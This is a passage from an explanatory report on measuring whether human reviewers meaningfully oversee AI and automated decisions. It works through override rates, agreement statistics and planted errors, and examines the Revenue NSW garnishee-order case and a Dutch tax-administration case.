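The EDPS also recommends that managers receive these figures regularly and that independent auditors examine the role of people as well as the software. It describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment and warns against using it as a formal test of compliance. The warning is sensible because an organisation could tick the box for measuring overrides without knowing what rate to expect.

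### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose two teams each check 1,000 AI outputs and never spoil a correct one:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs the team corrects | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 72 |

The override rate depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers notice. A team with a good model and careful reviewers can therefore have the same override rate as a team with a worse model whose reviewers miss most of its errors. In the symbols used for the routing threshold, the rate equals *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *r* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. These three values can't be worked out from the override rate alone.

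The bank therefore has to work out what override rate to expect. Of the 50 applicants the agent flags each month, 41 are honest, so careful investigators would override about 82% of the flags. If they overrode only 20%, at least 31 honest people would not get an account. The 50 files in the random sample need almost no overrides. Careful investigators would therefore have a combined rate of about 41%, which is far from the rate for either group and can stay the same while the review of one group gets worse.

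A high override rate can also be a warning. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and it shouldn't be used until that is fixed. Taken literally, this would rule out the bank's screening agent, which seems too strict because most alarms in a search for rare cases are bound to be false. The criticism is fair for a system that makes final decisions and needs constant correction. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is more cautious and treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

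### Response time and agreement

An average response time can obscure very short reviews. If an investigator spends 58 minutes on each of half her files and two minutes on each of the rest, her average is still 30 minutes. The share of files decided in under five minutes would be more informative, but it also has limits. Some files are easy, and an investigator who knows about the measure can leave a file open without reviewing it.

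A measure of agreement between reviewers needs to correct for chance. Suppose two investigators independently decide on the same 100 files and each grants access in 90. They both grant access in 82 files, both refer the customer in 2 and disagree about 16, so they agree on 84%. If each had chosen the 90 files at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so these investigators differ widely on what looks like fraud.

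Two people who both copy the agent will always agree, so perfect agreement isn't proof of quality either. An outlier may be the best reviewer. If nine people each accept 99% of an agent's proposals and a tenth accepts 85%, the tenth may be the only one reading them. The bank has only two investigators, so it can see that they differ but can't tell which one is the outlier.

### Reviewing closed cases again

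In a **blind re-review**, a second person decides a closed case without seeing the first decision or the AI's output. At the EDPS's example rate of 10%, the bank would repeat ten of its 100 reviews each month, which would take about five hours.

A random sample of ten cases would often include no referrals, because most reviewed applicants are honest. The bank could instead pick five cases in which the investigator granted access and five in which she referred the customer, as long as it doesn't tell the second reader about the split. It would then have to weight the results when estimating an overall error rate, because referrals are overrepresented in the sample.

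When the two decisions differ, either reader may be wrong, so the bank's trained deputy could settle the disagreement. Re-review only finds mistakes that one reader makes and the other doesn't. If both investigators accept a new kind of forged payslip, re-review won't catch the error.

The EDPS and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both suggest having reviewers regularly decide some cases without the system's help. Comparing those decisions with ones made with the agent's help would show the bank whether the agent makes investigators' decisions better or worse.

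### Working out the catch rate from planted errors

When the bank plants errors, it knows the right answer in advance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares planting errors to "mystery shopping", in which a company sends pretend customers to test its staff. For example, if the bank plants five wrong assessments a month among the investigators' files, and the investigators catch 32 of the 50 planted over ten months, they have caught 64%.

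With so few cases, luck has a large effect. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *x* is the measured rate of 0.64, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. The middle of the interval is (0.64 + 0.038)/1.077, or 63%. The part after the ± sign is 0.138/1.077, or about 13 percentage points. The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 76%.

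In the earlier example of a test before launch, investigators caught 35 of 50 errors, or 70%. The fall to 64% doesn't show that they have become careless, because a difference of three errors could easily be chance. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the bank would need about 350 planted errors, which would take almost six years at this pace.

Fifty planted errors can still reveal a large difference. Suppose 25 were honest applicants whom the agent wrongly flagged, and the investigators cleared 22 of them. The other 25 were fraudsters whom the agent wrongly cleared, and the investigators caught only 10. The confidence intervals are roughly 70 to 96% and 23 to 59%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The investigators are good at clearing honest applicants and poor at catching fraudsters the agent missed, but neither is visible in the overall rate of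 64%.

The EDPS recommends planted cases only where they don't harm people or the reviewers' performance. The bank should invent the applicants, make sure that no planted file can trigger a police report, and mark the entries so that they don't distort its ordinary statistics. It should also subtract the time these cases take from the investigators' workload.

### When the record discourages overrides

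Measures that make human decisions easier to audit also make it easier to monitor the people who make them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes how this affected advisers at the Polish employment service. According to their handbook, the system recorded any change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct a job seeker's category, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm, partly because they feared punishment.

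Accepting the algorithm's answer was safer for the advisers, whether or not it was right. A bank creates the same incentive if its software requires a written reason for every override but lets people accept with one click. IMDA's suggestion for high-risk actions avoids this by having the person write a justification before either approving or rejecting. If that takes too long, the bank can require reasons for all overrides, and for acceptances in a random sample of cases chosen before the investigator decides.

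The bank can also separate learning from discipline. Investigators could see their own results on planted errors and discuss them with a trainer, while the process owner sees only the team's results. The owner would lose little, because individual results are too uncertain to rank people by. An investigator who catches 16 of her 25 planted errors has a true catch rate of perhaps 45 to 80%. The bank would open an individual's entries only for a stated reason, such as a customer's complaint or a suspected bribe.

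This could let a persistently careless investigator go unnoticed for longer. The EDPS advises responding to failures by looking for their underlying causes instead of scapegoats. In the invented log, following this advice would have led the bank to the faulty timer that caused 31 of the 60 missing reviews.

### An officer, a report and thousands of debtors

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, added a person to a workflow without a usable record of the decision. The agency can issue a garnishee order, which requires a bank to take money from a debtor's account, usually without advance notice. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reports that the agency issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and about 1.5 million in 2017–18.

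From 2016, Revenue NSW's software selected debtors and sent orders to banks overnight, without anyone's approval. Complaints rose as the number of orders grew. Some came from people who discovered at a supermarket till that their account was empty. In March 2019, after the Ombudsman questioned whether the automated process was lawful, Revenue NSW began requiring an authorised officer to approve each batch of orders before the software sent it.

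A process diagram would show this as a human decision point, because the orders waited for the officer's approval. She received a single summary report, typically covering thousands of people, with a traffic light for each rule. One green light meant that everyone on the list was between 18 and 70, and another meant that the system had no record of anyone on it having died. If all the lights were green, she approved the batch.

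The lights were almost always green, because the software had already used the same rules to choose the debtors. A red light could appear only if the programming or the data contained an error. The officer was therefore checking whether the software had applied its rules consistently. She could hardly spot a debtor whose circumstances the rules had overlooked, because the report didn't include those circumstances.

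The lawyers who advised on the system disagreed about several points but agreed that the law required an officer to think about the decision and reach her own conclusion, not just rubber-stamp the report. It proved impossible to establish whether officers had done so. Until May 2021, the report contained no statement of the legal condition for issuing an order. Until March 2022, it also lacked an explanation of what each green light meant and a prompt for the officer to confirm that she had reached the conclusion the law required.

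Revenue NSW argued that its officers were trained, understood the rules and had made lawful decisions. The Ombudsman had no testimony to the contrary, and the records didn't settle the matter either way. He therefore made different findings for the different periods:

| Period | Human role | Finding about fines |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None when the orders went out | Contrary to law |
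| March 2019 to March 2022 | An officer approved the summary report | Wrong, because the system gave officers no clear and complete basis for decisions and didn't fully record them |
| Since March 2022 | An officer approves a fuller report and ticks a box | No adverse finding |

The agency had suspended the system for much of the middle period, but the finding is still unusual and useful. The Ombudsman criticised the agency for running a process in which nobody could tell whether officers had thought about their decisions, without concluding that they had failed to do so.

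The tick box helped the agency's legal position more than it improved the evidence. According to the state's Solicitor General, a ticked box is initial evidence that the officer followed the required process, and anyone challenging an order would have to prove otherwise. He also acknowledged that an officer might tick it without reading the report. Better evidence would include the time an officer spent on each batch, the questions she asked, the orders she stopped, and her response to a planted case with a problem that no traffic light covers.

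The Ombudsman recommended that if a debtor has written to the agency about his circumstances, the agency should either handle the case manually or flag the letter for the officer to read before she approves the order. This would give the officer something to decide, because she would have information that the software hadn't already assessed. Revenue NSW committed to implementing all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to the NSW Government.

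The officer's approval may also have protected debtors less than two other changes did. Since August 2016, the agency has told banks to leave a minimum sum in each account, a limit similar to the bank's cap on transfers from new accounts. In September 2018, it began using a machine learning model to exclude people likely to be vulnerable. Complaints that the NSW Ombudsman could act on fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 in 2017–18, before any officer was approving batches. The Ombudsman thinks the two changes probably explain much of the overall decline.

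A more recent Dutch case also involved missing proof. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) wrote to the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, in August about the tools it uses to select people for checks. Being selected as a risk must not significantly affect anyone until a person has meaningfully intervened. In its published response, the Belastingdienst lists the regulator's concerns, including that such intervention didn't always take place, or that the administration couldn't yet demonstrate it.

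Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, so the regulator didn't have to establish which of the two was true. A debtor in New South Wales, by contrast, would have to prove that the officer hadn't read her report. The Belastingdienst had until 1 December 2025 to produce a plan for testing its selection tools, including the human part.
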